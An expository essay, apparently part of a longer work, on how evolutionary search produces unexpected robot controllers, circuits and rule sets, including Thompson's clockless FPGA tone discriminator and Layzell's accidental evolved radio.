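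Even here, the robot could in principle use its surroundings instead of memory. A reactive robot could swerve towards the light and then follow the wall on that side to the junction, so that its position in the corridor would show which side the light had been on. This would work only if nothing moved the robot off the wall on the way. A recurrent network can keep the information wherever the robot is.

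Memory also helps when a robot needs a sequence of readings because a single one contains little information. Yamauchi and Beer, whose work Meyer and colleagues also survey, evolved networks that identified which of two landmarks a robot was circling. The networks used changes in the sonar signal as the robot went round.

Sensor readings can also change meaning from one environment to another. Nolfi and Parisi extended the wall-and-cylinder experiment to arenas with either dark or white walls. Dark surfaces reflect less infrared light, so the same reading can correspond to different distances. They added two output units that supplied target values for the motors. At the start of each robot's test, a learning procedure adjusted the inherited weights to bring the motor outputs closer to those targets. This let each robot adapt to its arena, and over the generations robots evolved that learned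 to find the cylinder faster and faster.

Evolution can also produce a memory that the designer did not plan. Lehman and colleagues describe digital organisms, small evolving programs, that had to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense nutrients underneath them and tell when to turn, but nothing marked the end of the trail. The researchers expected the best organisms to go one step too far and incur a small penalty. One run instead evolved an organism that counted its steps and stopped exactly at the end, even though the task had seemed to make memory useless. A fixed count would presumably fail on a trail of another length.

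### One network for two tasks

A controller with memory may not need the engineer's layout of a separate circuit for each task. Izquierdo and Bührmann (2008), in *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network*, studied a network that evolved for two very different tasks, walking and chemotaxis (moving in response to a chemical). Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, explain that this network did each task in a different body with no change to its parameters, so changing the body was enough to change the behaviour.

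Candadai and Izquierdo evolved a simulated agent to do two tasks with the same body, sensors and motors. It saw through seven rays, each measuring the distance to whatever crossed it. In one task, the agent had to move sideways to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines of the same width. In the other, it had to balance a pole, which it could see only when the pole crossed a ray. It received no signal indicating which task it was doing, and its weights stayed fixed throughout.

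To find out whether the tasks used separate circuits, the researchers first looked for the smallest network that could do each one. They varied the number of interneurons, the units between the sensors and the motors, and ran 100 independent searches for each size.

| Best network with two interneurons | Circles and lines | Pole |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved for circles and lines only | 98.5% | Slightly better than random |
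| Evolved for the pole only | No better than random | 98.4% |
| Evolved for both | 95.8% | 95.4% |

Each task alone needed at least two interneurons, and two were also enough for both together. If each task needs both units, the two tasks cannot use separate circuits. Controllers trained on only one task did poorly on the other, so the tasks were not so alike that solving one solved the other. The search multiplied the two scores together, so a controller could not do well by excelling at one task and failing the other.

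The argument depends on the minimum being right, but that minimum is only the smallest size at which the searches succeeded. They could have missed a solution with one interneuron. Using such a small network also made sharing necessary. A larger network would have had room to divide the tasks, and the experiment does not show whether evolution would have divided them.

If both units take part in everything, listing the job of each one explains very little. Randall Beer, who introduced this agent and the task with circles and lines, had evolved "dynamical nervous systems" for walking, chemotaxis, learning and telling objects apart. With Gallagher, he extended the method to agents that combine vision with walking and to a task that requires short-term memory. For some of the evolved networks, he also analysed how the state of the whole network changes over time.

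In the agent that Candadai and Izquierdo used, each interneuron has a state s that follows the equation

τ ds/dt = −s + (weighted outputs of the interneurons) + (weighted outputs of the sensors).

The time constant τ sets how slowly the state responds. Suppose the input to a single unconnected unit with τ = 2 jumps from 0 to 4. The state moves towards 4 but reaches only about 2.5 after 2 units of time. Its value therefore depends on recent inputs as well as the present one, which gives the network its memory.

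With two interneurons, the state of the network is a point on a plane. If the sensor input stays constant, a map called a *phase portrait* can use arrows to show where the network moves from each point. An *attractor* is a point or cycle where the movement ends up, like the 20 mm distance where the one-sensor robot came to rest. Its *basin* is the set of starting points that lead to it. A network with two attractors could have one mode for catching and another for balancing, and switch between them by crossing from one basin to the other.

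Candadai and Izquierdo found no such modes. Every phase portrait they constructed, for either task, had a single resting point, and the network moved toward it from any starting state. Changing the sensor input moved the resting point. Some of its positions occurred in both tasks and others in only one.

While the agent is acting, its input changes before the network can settle, so the network is always moving toward a resting point that has already shifted. When the researchers compared these movements, they found a period in which the interneurons and motor units had almost exactly the same activity in both tasks, even though the agent was keeping the circle on the outermost ray when catching it and swinging the pole around the central rays when balancing it. The earlier part of each behaviour had brought the object to the right ray, and from there the same activity was enough to track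 it. A researcher who recorded only the two interneurons during this period could not have told which task the agent was doing.

This kind of explanation becomes harder in practice as networks grow. Hülse, Wischmann and colleagues, in *Dynamical Systems in the Sensorimotor Loop*, evolved minimal recurrent networks for robots and noted that the networks' small size made them easier to investigate thoroughly. A researcher can plot two interneurons on a plane but has no comparable picture for a hundred. Candadai and Izquierdo expect larger networks to reuse their units in similar ways, but did not test this.

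### When the body replaces a missing part

Which parts an engineer considers necessary also depends on assumptions about the body. Lehman and colleagues describe a six-legged robot that Cully and his collaborators prepared to keep walking after damage. Cully's team planned to first collect many different gaits in simulation. A robot with a broken leg could then use them as a guide and need under two minutes of trials to find a gait that still worked.

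To get a wide range of gaits, the researchers used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best design found for each combination of chosen features. The features were the fractions of time each of the robot's six feet touched the ground. One combination might have each foot down half the time, and another might have one foot never touching the ground. For each combination, the algorithm searched for the fastest gait.

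The algorithm found a way to walk in which each of the robot's six feet touched the ground 0 per cent of the time, a combination the researchers had assumed would stay empty. On video, the simulated robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows with its feet in the air. The measurement skipped the first few tenths of a second to exclude the starting position, which gave the robot time to turn over.

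Lehman and colleagues class the elbow gait as a valid solution because the robot walked without using its feet. The researchers had taken "no foot contact" to mean "no use of the legs", but the requirement covered only the feet. The gait also suited the purpose of the collection, since it might be useful for a robot whose feet had broken off.

The same paper describes two similar cases with robot arms. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled an arm's gripper so that it could not open, and expected the arm only to push a small box around the table. The algorithm found ways to strike the box that forced the gripper open, and the gripper then held the box firmly. In an experiment by Moriarty and Miikkulainen, a change to the simulator accidentally disabled the main motor of an arm that had to reach points in mid-air. The evolved controllers turned the elbow slowly away from the target and then whipped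 it back, so that inertia swung the whole robot round. They repeated this until the arm reached the target. The researchers discovered the fault when they watched the arm to find out why evolution was taking five times as long as before.

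## What did evolution build on a chip when no design rules applied?

The robots in the previous section could do without certain parts because their bodies and surroundings did some of the work. A component on a chip is also affected by its surroundings, which include its neighbours, the silicon around them and the power supply they share. Circuit designers try to prevent these effects, but Thompson, at the University of Sussex, let a search use them freely. On a real chip, he evolved a circuit with no clock and no rules about how its parts could connect. The circuit worked, but three years later he still could not explain one step in its operation.

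### A chip, two tones and no clock

The chip was a *field-programmable gate array* (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can change. Thompson used the Xilinx XC6216, which had 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could combine two or three signals from its four neighbours using a simple rule such as AND or OR. In each direction, it sent out either its own result or a signal from another neighbour, so it could compute a result and relay a signal at the same time.

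Thompson used a corner of the chip measuring 10 by 10 cells. Eighteen bits set the function and connections of each cell, so a genotype of 1,800 bits described the whole corner. The program wrote this string directly into the chip's memory. No string could damage the chip, because its wiring could not join two outputs, so the program never had to check a design before trying it.

The circuit had one input and one output. The input received a square wave, a voltage that switches between two levels, at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz. The output had to stay at 5 volts for one frequency and at 0 volts for the other. Thompson meant this task as a first step towards signal processing, though such a circuit could also decode data sent over a telephone line as two tones.

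The circuit had to distinguish a cycle of 100 microseconds from one of 1,000. This is trivial with a clock, since the circuit can count ticks during each cycle. A capacitor that charges slowly through a resistor would also work, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal that passed once through all 100 cells would emerge within half a microsecond. Many people thought the task was impossible.

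A clock also makes it possible to treat the cells as logic gates. Each cell is a group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that its output soon reaches one of two extremes, which engineers call 1 and 0. They can safely ignore the voltages in between only if every cell has time to settle before its inputs change. A loop, in which a cell's output eventually returns to its own input, can prevent a cell from settling. The usual design rule therefore lets loops act only at set moments, such as clock ticks. Thompson dropped this rule, so the search could use the voltages in between.

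Thompson had one encouraging precedent, a circuit he had evolved earlier in a simulation of the same kind of chip (Layzell, 1998, *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*). The circuit oscillated at 4 kHz, although its 100 gates each responded in about a nanosecond. It combined two fast oscillations of nearly equal frequency, which drift in and out of step at a rate equal to the difference between their frequencies. For example, oscillations at 20.000 and 20.004 MHz fall into step 4,000 times a second. An analyst could discover this because a simulator contains only the physics that somebody put into it, but the new circuit would run on silicon.

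### Scoring and breeding the circuits

To test a genotype, the program reset the chip, loaded the string and played ten half-second bursts of sound to the input, five of each tone in random order. An electronic integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. The fitness function compared the totals for the two tones:

fitness = c × | k₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

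Here c is a fixed scaling factor, and k₁ and k₂ differ by less than 1 per cent. When they were equal, useless circuits got a small score, because even a plain wire from input to output gives slightly different readings for the two tones, and the search got stuck at that score. Thompson adjusted the constants until a wire scored zero.

Suppose an output that stays high throughout a burst gives a reading of 2, and one that stays low gives 0. An output that copies the input is high half the time, so it gives 1. Ignoring the scaling factor, some possible circuits would score as follows.

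| Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz | Sums of readings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | Copies the input | 5 and 5 | 0 |
| High | High | 10 and 10 | 0 |
| High | Copies the input | 10 and 5 | 5 |
| High | Low | 10 and 0 | 10 |
| Low | High | 0 and 10 | 10 |

A circuit that handles only one tone correctly gets half marks, and smaller improvements also count. Thompson's earlier attempts, which scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between 0 and 1, failed. The last two rows get equal marks because the formula ignores the sign of the difference. Thompson recommended leaving such choices open, since a search finds a solution more easily when more solutions exist.

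The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation the program copied the best one unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank. On average, the best circuit had twice as many offspring as the middle-ranked one. The program applied crossover with a probability of 0.7 and flipped an average of 2.7 bits per genotype. Each test took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits needed about two weeks of testing. Thompson puts the whole run at two to three weeks, during which he worked on something else.

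An oscilloscope on the output pin showed him what the best circuit was doing at each stage.

| Generation | Output of the best circuit |
|---|---|
| Start | Constant 5 volts for both tones |
| 220 | A copy of the input, with a very fast ripple on the high part |
| 650 | High for 1 kHz with occasional drops, still a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
| 1,100 | Almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for 1 kHz, a copy of the input for 10 kHz |
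| 1,400 | Mostly high for 1 kHz and mostly low for 10 kHz, with irregular waveforms |
| 2,800 | Low for 1 kHz, high for 10 kHz with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | Correct for both tones apart from infrequent spikes |
| 4,100 | Correct, with no visible spikes |

The ripple at generation 220 was already faster than the cells can switch between 0 and 1, so the output hovered slightly below its normal high voltage. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer." The evolved circuits were using logic gates as analogue amplifiers. The search also followed a route that a designer would probably have avoided. By generation 1,100 it had produced a neat response to one tone, but by 1,400 this had been replaced by an untidy response to both, which scored higher under the formula. Later the high and low outputs swapped.

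Thompson took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. Its output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed, with no delay that he could see.

### Thirty-two cells

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path by which a signal could reach the output. Only about half of the circuit's cells and wires lay on such a path. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, fixed its result at 0 or 1 and tested the circuit again. If performance did not suffer, the program left the cell fixed and tried another. The tests missed the small influence of a few cells in one corner, but fixing all of them visibly harmed performance, so Thompson checked these cells himself by watching the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time. This left 32 cells that he could not fix without making the circuit worse.

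Some of the 32 cells had no wired path to the output. Holding one of these, in the top-left corner, at a constant value caused only stray pulses or a short delay when the tone changed. Doing the same to another, at the bottom right, badly damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used its output. Two working connections passed through that cell. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells affected their immediate neighbours through the shared power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

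In one popular retelling, the circuit has 37 gates, five of them unconnected, and stops working when those five lose power. Thompson's paper gives a total of 32 cells. He held the unconnected cells' outputs constant rather than cutting their power, and the effects ranged from slight to severe.

The circuit may use so few cells partly because evolutionary search favours designs that tolerate mutations. Layzell describes tests in which the best possible design was fragile and a slightly inferior one tolerated most mutations. The population nearly always moved to the inferior design, because more of that design's offspring survived. A circuit can become more tolerant by relying on fewer cells. With 32 of 100 cells in use, roughly two thirds of all mutations fall in cells that don't affect the circuit's behaviour. Thompson thought this might be why the working part was so compact. He also thought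 that a human designer would need much more silicon for the same job, but he did not test this against a rival design and admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

The diagram of the final circuit is full of feedback loops and has no obvious modules. Thompson called this unsurprising, because the encoding did nothing to favour modules. The fitness function did not reward them either. He judged the lack of modules from how the diagram looked, and did not measure how densely different regions were connected.

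A loudspeaker filter that John Koza's group evolved suggests that chip physics was not essential to this outcome. A crossover filter sends low notes to a large speaker (the woofer) and high notes to a small one (the tweeter). Engineers design it as two independent filters, but according to Layzell, the evolved version had numerous connections between the woofer's part and the tweeter's part. When Layzell wrote, this filter existed only in simulation, where its parts could affect each other only in ways that the simulator's electrical model allowed.

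### How fragile was it?

Thompson measured the case of the chip at about 31 °C, give or take 5 degrees, while the circuit was evolving, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that whole 10-degree range. Retellings often exaggerate the circuit's limits, describing it as working only at the temperature of one laboratory and only on one piece of silicon.

The circuit also tolerated some variation in frequency. At 31 °C the output stayed at 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and at 0 volts for any tone below 1.6 kHz. In between, it switched back and forth, spending more time at 5 volts as the frequency rose. Changing the temperature moved this band up or down. When Thompson heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time. When he cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy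 evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump to 5 volts occasionally. The circuit's timing depended entirely on physical properties such as resistance and capacitance, which vary with temperature, so some drift was unavoidable. Layzell reasonably considered a range of 5 degrees either way small by conventional standards. But the circuit failed gradually outside that range, whereas a digital circuit usually works unchanged up to its thermal limit and then breaks down.

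To test how much the circuit depended on particular cells, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previous best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another circuit in the population came within 0.1 per cent of a perfect score, and 100 more generations of search restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back, the leading circuit again did worse and a different one worked perfectly. Performance was also worse on another chip of the same type that had not been used during the evolution. The circuit was therefore fitted to its own region of silicon, but a fairly small adjustment could fit it to another. To make the search account for such differences in advance, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on several chips at different temperatures.

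### How the circuit measured a pulse

Thompson and Layzell spent some of the next three years trying to work out how the circuit distinguished the tones, and reported their findings in 1999. They also asked whether engineers could rely on it to keep working. Evolutionary tests are short, and a circuit with feedback loops can in principle behave well for a long time and then switch to another mode.

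Researchers studying the evolved circuit noticed that its output was always fully high or fully low, even when it flickered. This suggested that ordinary logic might describe at least part of the circuit. They drew its logic diagram as if every cell were a proper logic gate, and divided the diagram into three parts, A, B and C.

According to the diagram, all the gates in parts A and B should settle to fixed values within 20 nanoseconds of the input going high. An AND gate with a 0 on one input outputs 0 whatever is on the other, and several gates of this kind were arranged so that a high input broke every loop in those parts. Part C was a selector that fed its output back to itself with a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. While the input was high, it could hold its last value, like a one-bit memory, and this value was the output of the whole circuit.

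The output changed only when the input fell from high to low. One short pulse was enough to send the output high, where further short pulses left it, and one long pulse was enough to send it low. The circuit ignored the length of the gaps between pulses and needed as little as 200 nanoseconds of low input on either side. It was therefore responding to the length of the high half of each cycle, which lasts 500 microseconds at 1 kHz and 50 microseconds at 10 kHz, rather than to frequency as such. The correct output appeared within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end.

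This left a puzzle. If all the gates froze within 20 nanoseconds of the start of a pulse, no gate was counting or oscillating while the pulse went on. Yet when it ended, something in the circuit differed according to whether it had lasted 50 or 500 microseconds. Thompson and Layzell suspected that they had missed some activity, and they looked for it in several ways:

- They measured the chip's power consumption, which rises when voltages inside it change. It fell to its resting level during the pulse.
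- They connected internal signals one at a time to an outside pin. This sometimes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they managed to observe at least one signal from every loop while the circuit was working. None of them changed during the pulse.
- They built a small detector out of two spare cells to catch pulses too brief to show up at the pin, and it caught none.

The researchers then tried to reproduce the circuit in simulation and in other hardware. In the simulation, they varied the delays and stray capacitances over a wide range. The simulated gates froze within a few tens of nanoseconds, as the real ones did, but the simulated circuit never told the tones apart. They also built a version from separate multiplexer chips, wired to imitate the insides of the FPGA and its relative delays. It also failed to tell the tones apart and was inactive during the pulse, so both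 copies lacked whatever recorded the pulse's length in the original.

Thompson and Layzell also examined the first circuit in the run that responded to frequency. After each pulse, its output oscillated at one of two rates, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate ancestor always oscillated at the slower rate. The two circuits had identical logic diagrams. The mutations had changed only details such as where a cell took an input it did not use, which affects the electrical arrangement but not the logic.

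In the final circuit, part A still behaved much like this ancestor. When a pulse ended, part A began to oscillate, and the first 100 nanoseconds of the oscillation differed between short and long pulses. Parts B and C turned that difference into a steady output. Thompson and Layzell could simulate this second stage, which depended on exact delays in the connections from A to B and C. All of the unconnected cells lay on or next to those connections. Varying the delays in the simulation had an effect similar to interfering with the unconnected cells on the chip. So these cells probably fine-tuned the delays, a much more modest role than the mysterious one in retellings.

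Thompson and Layzell could not explain how the length of a pulse determined the state from which part A started. They ruled out hidden activity, drifting pairs of oscillations like those in the earlier simulated circuit, gates stuck between 0 and 1, and heating of the chip by its own current. Their best guess was that some unidentified stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged during the pulse. If so, the search had found a substitute for the capacitor that Thompson had withheld.

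The analysis only slightly changes the picture of a circuit without modules. Each of the three parts had something like a job. Part A produced an oscillation that reflected the length of the pulse, part B helped to interpret it, and part C mainly held the answer. But the parts were less independent than an engineer's modules would be. They also relied on delays of a few nanoseconds and on nearby cells with no logical connection to them.

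Thompson and Layzell concluded that the circuit was highly unlikely to start misbehaving after a long delay, even though they did not know how its timing worked. Every time the input goes high, the loops stop and the gates return to fixed values. This happens 1,000 times a second with the lower tone, so a disturbance in the loops cannot build up over hours or days. The argument covers faults that arise from the circuit's own dynamics, but not ageing of the chip or changes in temperature, which could alter the unexplained timing step directly.

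### Circuits that used the laboratory

This kind of analysis was slow on FPGAs because test equipment can't reach most of a chip's interior. Layzell therefore built the evolvable motherboard, a larger device whose connections he could reach with his instruments. It was a board of electronic switches into which he could plug components such as transistors. A program could set the switches to connect the components in any combination.

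In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), Bird and Layzell describe what happened when he used it to evolve oscillators. The components were ten transistors, and the target was a steady signal at 25 kHz. As in Thompson's experiment, the circuit had no capacitors to set the timing. A genetic algorithm loaded each candidate onto the board and took 20 samples of its output over about 2 milliseconds. The fitness function was

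fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (25 kHz − |25 kHz − f|)

where a is the average strength of the signal, f its average frequency, f_min and f_max the lowest and highest frequencies among the samples, and k a constant. The ratio f_min / f_max rewarded steadiness. If f was 60 Hz or less, the score was just a. Layzell added this limit to exclude the 50 Hz hum of the British mains, which a circuit might pick up from the wiring.

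He included the term *a* because random networks of transistors hardly ever oscillate. In early trials without it, no candidate scored anything, so the search could not progress. The term rewarded any strong output, even noise, which gave the search candidates to build on.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency, but they were as hard to explain as Thompson's circuit. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type shifted the frequency by up to 30 per cent, and a simulation with all the expected stray capacitance did not oscillate.

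Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. Their outputs were weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score. The copper tracks of the motherboard served as an aerial. They were connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, which made the circuit extremely sensitive to faint signals. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near and stayed up until the hand went away or the person touched an electrical earth.

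Unlike Thompson's circuit, which did its intended job in an unplanned way, the evolved radio scored well without doing its job. Layzell wanted a circuit that generated a signal, but the fitness function measured only whether a signal was present. He had foreseen and excluded one outside source of signal, the mains.

Laboratory equipment affected other circuits too. Some worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was connected, because current leaked to earth through it. He confirmed this explanation in a simulation, where the circuit worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. Several oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Reloading the same design restored them, with the iron on or off, but only if the program set the switches in the original order. Bird and Layzell infer that these circuits needed some starting condition, such as an electric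 charge, that only that order produced.

Bird and Layzell were interested in the radio mainly as a new sensor. They argue that a simulated search could not have produced it, because a programmer has to decide in advance which features of the world can affect a simulated circuit. Nobody would have included radio waves in a simulation of an oscillator. The argument is convincing for any influence the simulation leaves out. The researchers did not know every influence on the physical circuits either, which is why those experiments were so hard to analyse.

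They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor in this way. In 1958 Gordon Pask passed current between electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution. Metal threads grew where the current was strongest and dissolved elsewhere. He rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which let the threads grow further, and in about half a day he trained a device to distinguish tones of 50 and 100 Hz. Like the evolved circuits, it used a material that responds to many influences and a reward that depended only on results. But this was not evolutionary search, because Pask had one growing structure and no population of genotypes.

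### A rule set that was too short

Software also has surroundings, namely the program that runs it. Babak Hodjat found an example while testing EC-Star, a system that spreads evolutionary search over many computers. The test problem was a multiplexer, in which some input bits form an address and the correct output is the data bit at that address. In the 11-bit version, three address bits select one of eight data bits.

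*Asynchronous Evolution of Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2023), which reports later multiplexer runs with EC-Star, describes each candidate in such a search as a set of rules, each with one or more conditions. Candidates in those runs could have up to 256 rules with up to 64 conditions each. Hodjat's earlier search produced solutions with fewer rules than the problem seemed to need. The experimenters suspected a mistake in the scoring, so they tried a solution on every possible input, of which an 11-bit multiplexer has 2,048, and it got all of them right. It could do this with so few rules because the code that applied the rules evaluated them in a particular order, and the evolved rules relied on that order.

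A tiny multiplexer shows how order can save rules. Suppose that the output should equal bit x when the address is 0 and bit y when the address is 1. If each rule has to be correct by itself, four are necessary:

- address 0 and x = 0: output 0
- address 0 and x = 1: output 1
- address 1 and y = 0: output 0
- address 1 and y = 1: output 1

If the software tries the rules from the top and uses the first one that fits, three are enough: the first, the third, and then "output 1" with no conditions. The last rule by itself is wrong half the time, but the software reaches it only when neither of the others applies, so it has conditions that nobody wrote down. For the 11-bit version, the same method reduces 16 rules to nine. EC-Star's evolved rules may have used the order in a more complicated way, but the principle is the same.

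Some designers now provide this shortcut deliberately. *EVOTER* (2022) describes a system that evolves sets of rules, each ending with a default rule that applies when no other does. The search often finds the most common action first, as the default, and then adds rules for the exceptions.

Hodjat's rules did the intended job, so neither the scoring nor the test was at fault. But the rules depended on the order in which a program applied them, much as Thompson's circuit depended on its patch of silicon, and a different order could give wrong answers. Hodjat's group could find the whole explanation by reading the code, whereas nobody could read off every electrical property of Thompson's chip, the XC6216.

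### Repeating the experiment on newer chips

Work like Thompson's became difficult when Xilinx stopped making the XC6200 series. The bits that configure an FPGA are its *bitstream*, and Xilinx had published what each bit in that series did. Manufacturers later kept such details secret and encrypted the bitstreams, so evolutionary searches had no dependable way to change a circuit directly. In 2015 Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser published a full description of the bitstream of another chip, the Lattice iCE40, which they had reverse-engineered.

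Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, used this chip to evolve circuits without a clock. They worked with a block of 6 by 16 cells, each with 864 configuration bits. The block had almost 83,000 bits in total, compared with Thompson's 1,800. To keep the search manageable, they limited each cell to one logical operation and to signals from at most two of its eight neighbours. Most random circuits produced no output, so the program tried a few dozen until one scored above zero, then started the population from that one.

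Whitley and colleagues modelled their main experiment on another of Thompson's circuits, an oscillator with a target frequency. The chip's output drove a pulse counter for one second, and the score was 1 divided by the difference between the count and the target. An error of 100 pulses scored 0.01, an error of four scored 0.25, and an error of one scored 1. The best circuit reached 0.25 after 70 generations and 1 about five generations later. But its pulses looked irregular on an oscilloscope, and later measurements of its frequency were off by as much as 100 Hz. Whitley and colleagues name the short test and the uneven scoring as possible causes. A circuit whose frequency wanders will sometimes hit the target by luck during a one-second test, and one lucky test can score a hundred times as much as a typical one.

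They also loaded the oscillator onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no output, and the third ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output stopped, and normal behaviour returned when the chip cooled. After being refrigerated at 7 °C, the chip gave no proper output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

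Evolution was only part of the reason for this sensitivity. Whitley and colleagues designed a simple oscillator by hand, a ring of cells in which each one triggers the next, and ran it on four chips. Its frequency varied by about 6 per cent, from 9.37 to 9.91 MHz. Any circuit that takes its timing from the natural speed of its cells will vary from chip to chip. But the hand-designed ring still oscillated on all four chips, which suggests that the evolved circuit depended on more than the speed of its original chip.

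In 2021 the group was still trying to evolve a tone discriminator. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that a replication of Thompson's experiment produced one, also on an iCE40, after mapping his cells onto the newer chip. The new set-up could load over 130 times as many designs per second as earlier ones, which removes one of the main obstacles to such searches. Since evolution had now solved the same problem on a different make of chip, the original success probably didn't depend on some rare peculiarity of the XC6216. One way to test Thompson and Layzell's guess about stray capacitance would be to examine the second circuit as they examined the first.

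## Why does search reach some designs long before others?

Nolfi's controllers, Thompson's circuit and Hodjat's rules all worked, but none had the structure their designers expected. This is partly because each search scored only behaviour. Thompson stressed that his circuits were judged by what they did "and on no other criterion". A circuit therefore scored no higher for being easy for an engineer to understand.

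This explains why a search does not favour the intended architecture, but not why it arrives at one alternative instead of another. Nine other designs scored the same as the equal split of the pumps, so the equal split was unlikely to turn up first even if all ten were equally likely. In most real problems, some designs are much more likely than others because they arise from many more genotypes, lie at the end of a gradual series of improvements, or survive mutation better. These causes often act together, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for that of another.

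### Two designs, one better than the other

Suppose one random genotype in 1,000 produces design A, which works, and one in 1,000,000 produces design B, which works better. If a program draws 5,000 genotypes independently at random, the probability that it misses A is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7 per cent.

| Random genotypes tested | Chance of finding A | Chance of finding B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 0.1% |
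| 5,000 | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| 250,000 | almost 100% | 22.1% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63.2% |

B's score is not part of this calculation, because a higher score helps a design only after the search has produced it. Even if B were a hundred times as good as A, the program would still find A first about 1,000 times out of 1,001. Thompson's run tested about 250,000 circuits, so even a search of that length would probably miss B.

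The calculation assumes independent draws, but evolutionary search draws only its first population independently. Every later candidate is an altered copy of an earlier one, so the chance of finding B depends on which designs the population already contains. A population of copies of A may produce B within a few generations if the two differ by a single bit, but the search may never reach B if every genotype near A is useless.

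Treating search as a series of independent draws also ignores partial credit, the score a design earns for doing part of the task. Nolfi's program found working controllers after testing 100,000 of the 10^77 possible genotypes. Blind sampling could do that only if working controllers were fairly common, but a search that gives partial credit can reach extremely rare designs by building on those that partly work.

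### Robots that spun towards the light

Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, describe a search with few enough genotypes to count. They built eight robots, each 12 cm across with two light sensors and two motors, and put them in a pen with a lamp in the middle. The robots had to reach the lamp. When a robot reached it, the robot moved to a random place at the edge of the pen and started again.

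The search ran on the robots, without a central computer. Each robot broadcast its network's weights by infrared, one at a time and sometimes altered by one unit. Nearby robots could adopt these weights. The more often a robot reached the lamp, the more it broadcast its own weights and the less it adopted others.

The network had two inputs. The first was 1 when the left sensor was brighter and 0 otherwise, and the second was constant. Each input connected to both motors, which gave four weights. Each weight was a whole number from −8 to 7, so there were 16^4, or 65,536, possible genotypes.

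A textbook solution for this type of robot comes from Valentino Braitenberg's book *Vehicles*. The robot curves left when the light is brighter on the left, and right when it is brighter on the right. Watson and colleagues set the weights for this behaviour by hand and tuned them as well as they could.

In many runs, the robots instead evolved to follow a looping path, always turning in the same direction and changing the radius of the curve according to the light. Other robots corrected their heading by reversing in a small arc, and a few drove to the lamp backwards.

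All the weights started at zero, which left the motors off, yet within 20 minutes the robots were reaching the lamp an average of four times a minute. They eventually did better than the hand-designed robots, on average across six runs of each. Watson and colleagues report a probability of 0.935 from a rank test, slightly below the usual standard of 0.95, so the advantage is likely but not firmly established.

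The looping robots took a less direct path than the hand-designed ones, but they went faster. The robots read their light sensors infrequently, so a fast robot could travel too far before it detected that its heading had changed. Watson and colleagues therefore had to run the hand-designed robots below the motors' top speed. They also suggested that looping might occupy more of the search space, tolerate differences between the robots better, or cope better with walls and collisions, but they did not test these explanations.

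Lehman and colleagues, who include Watson, later presented several of them as findings, without giving figures for any. They say spinning occupies an extremely large part of the genetic space, while the textbook design occupies a relatively tiny part because it needs a delicate balance between the two turns. They also say spinning is more robust to hardware differences and less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

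A rough count is possible because the direction of a turn depends only on which wheel runs faster. If the motors respond to the full range of the network's output, the 65,536 settings divide as follows.

| Behaviour | Settings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Turns the same way whichever sensor is brighter | 45,800 | 69.9% |
| Turns towards the brighter side | 6,580 | 10.0% |
| Turns away from the brighter side | 6,580 | 10.0% |
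| Does not turn in at least one of the two states | 6,576 | 10.0% |

Constant turning is thus about seven times as common as turning towards the light. This agrees with the direction of Lehman and colleagues' claim, although 10 per cent is not a tiny share. But the table counts turns, not successful robots. Many robots that turn constantly never reach the lamp, and a robot that turns towards the light can still fail by turning too sharply. The ratio among working designs could therefore be higher or lower than seven to one.

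The search started from four zeros, which gave looping another small advantage. Two changes of one unit are enough to make a robot turn constantly with a radius that depends on the light, while turning towards the brighter side takes at least three.

Looping may therefore have won because it scored higher, because more genotypes produce it, because it was more robust, or because it was closer to where the search started. The experiment does not separate these causes. A simulation could separate them, because 65,536 settings are few enough to test each one and all its neighbours.

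### Steps that lower the score

Search can fail to reach a high-scoring design if the designs next to it score badly. Thompson's program flipped each of a circuit's 1,800 bits with a probability of 0.0015. An improvement that needs one particular bit to flip therefore appears about once in 670 copies of the parent, which takes about 14 generations at 49 new circuits a generation.

Now suppose the improvement needs two particular bits to flip, and either flip alone ruins the circuit. Both flips must happen in the same copy, which occurs about once in 440,000 copies. Such a copy would take about 9,000 generations to appear, longer than Thompson's entire run.

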